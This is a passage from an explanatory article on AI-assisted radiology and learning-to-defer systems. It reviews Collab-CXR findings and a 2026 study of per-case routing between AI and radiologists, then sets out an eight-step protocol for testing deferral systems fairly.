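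Martin also separated the cases, but considered both accuracy and calibration, meaning how close a radiologist's average confidence is to their accuracy. Among radiologists with similar calibration, one whose unaided accuracy was a standard deviation lower gained 0.69 points more from AI, while one who was a standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more than others with similar accuracy. The calibration result makes sense, because someone who knows how often they are wrong can better judge when to accept advice. But the evidence is fairly weak, because neither relationship was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and the one for calibration disappeared under a different measure.

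Researchers can also use Collab-CXR to learn which way of working suits each case. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) used readings from the 159 radiologists who read different cases with and without AI. They trained a system to choose between the AI's prediction, a radiologist working alone and a radiologist who could see the prediction. The score was 1 minus the distance between the final probability and the correct answer (0 or 1).

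| Finding | AI alone | Radiologist with AI, every case | System's choice for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.697 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Abnormality of the heart or central chest | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.768 |

These figures include no penalty for consulting a radiologist. For airspace opacity, adding a radiologist helped a lot. For the other finding, AI alone scored better than a radiologist who could see its prediction, and the system scored no better than AI alone, even though it consulted a radiologist on 79% of X-rays. With a penalty of 0.02 points per consultation, the system consulted one on only 1.5% of X-rays and scored almost the same.

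The differences are uncertain because the test set seems to have been small, as all the reported shares of X-rays for which a radiologist was used are multiples of 1/65. The score also tends to be lower for radiologists who report their uncertainty accurately. If a finding is present in 70% of similar X-rays, a radiologist who always reports 100% scores 0.70 on average, while one who reports 70% scores 0.58. AI alone may therefore do well partly because its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1.

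The way a system presents its advice can also affect how well people decide. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better when the system told them it had deferred a case but didn't show them its prediction. In a simulation fitted to real responses, changing the confidence displayed with the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by about one percentage point, from 76.8% to 77.6% on questions about art and from 72.2% to 73.3% on detecting sarcasm. Researchers therefore need to test a deferral system with the screen its users will see.

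Collab-CXR still doesn't test deferral itself. The experimenters decided which cases came with AI predictions, so nobody received a case because a model was unsure about it. The cases were also old, and the readings had no consequences for patients.

### A protocol for testing

A deferral system's accuracy means little without comparisons. On CIFAR-10H, for example, a system that is right 96% of the time beats the average worker, who scores 94.9%, but not a majority vote of everyone who labelled the photograph, which is right 99% of the time. A useful test would go through these steps:

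1. **Separate the data.** Keep all the images of one patient or slide on the same side of the split. If the system will work with new people, test it on people who were not in the training data. If it tracks fatigue, test it on later sessions.
2. **Find out who wrote the reference labels.** Use an outside answer, such as a biopsy or a ruling by the person with authority. If only votes are available, leave each expert's vote out when scoring that expert, and report contested cases separately.
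3. **Keep real identities.** Let the system ask only people who labelled the case, and report how many cases this excludes. If the experts are pooled or simulated, publish the procedure and the accuracies it produces.
4. **Run the simple baselines.** These are the model alone, the best expert alone (chosen on validation data), a random expert, and a majority vote of all the experts. Add random assignment to the best expert and deferral of the model's least confident cases, both at the same coverage as the new system. If the reference label is itself the majority vote, the vote scores 100% by construction and can't serve as a baseline.
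5. **Match the workload.** Train for each coverage level of interest, set cut-offs on validation data, and report the coverage achieved and the number of people consulted per case. Give the accuracy at the planned workload as well as the area under the curve.
6. **Shuffle the experts.** Exchange their labels at random within each item, then retrain. If the gain survives, it doesn't come from knowing who is good at what.
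7. **Measure the uncertainty.** Compare systems on the same cases, and resample both cases and people to get margins of error. With three experts, the results may say little about a fourth.
8. **Try it with people.** Randomly assign real users to work alone, to receive deferred cases without the model's prediction, or to see the prediction. Record their accuracy and time, and how often they accept the model's mistakes.
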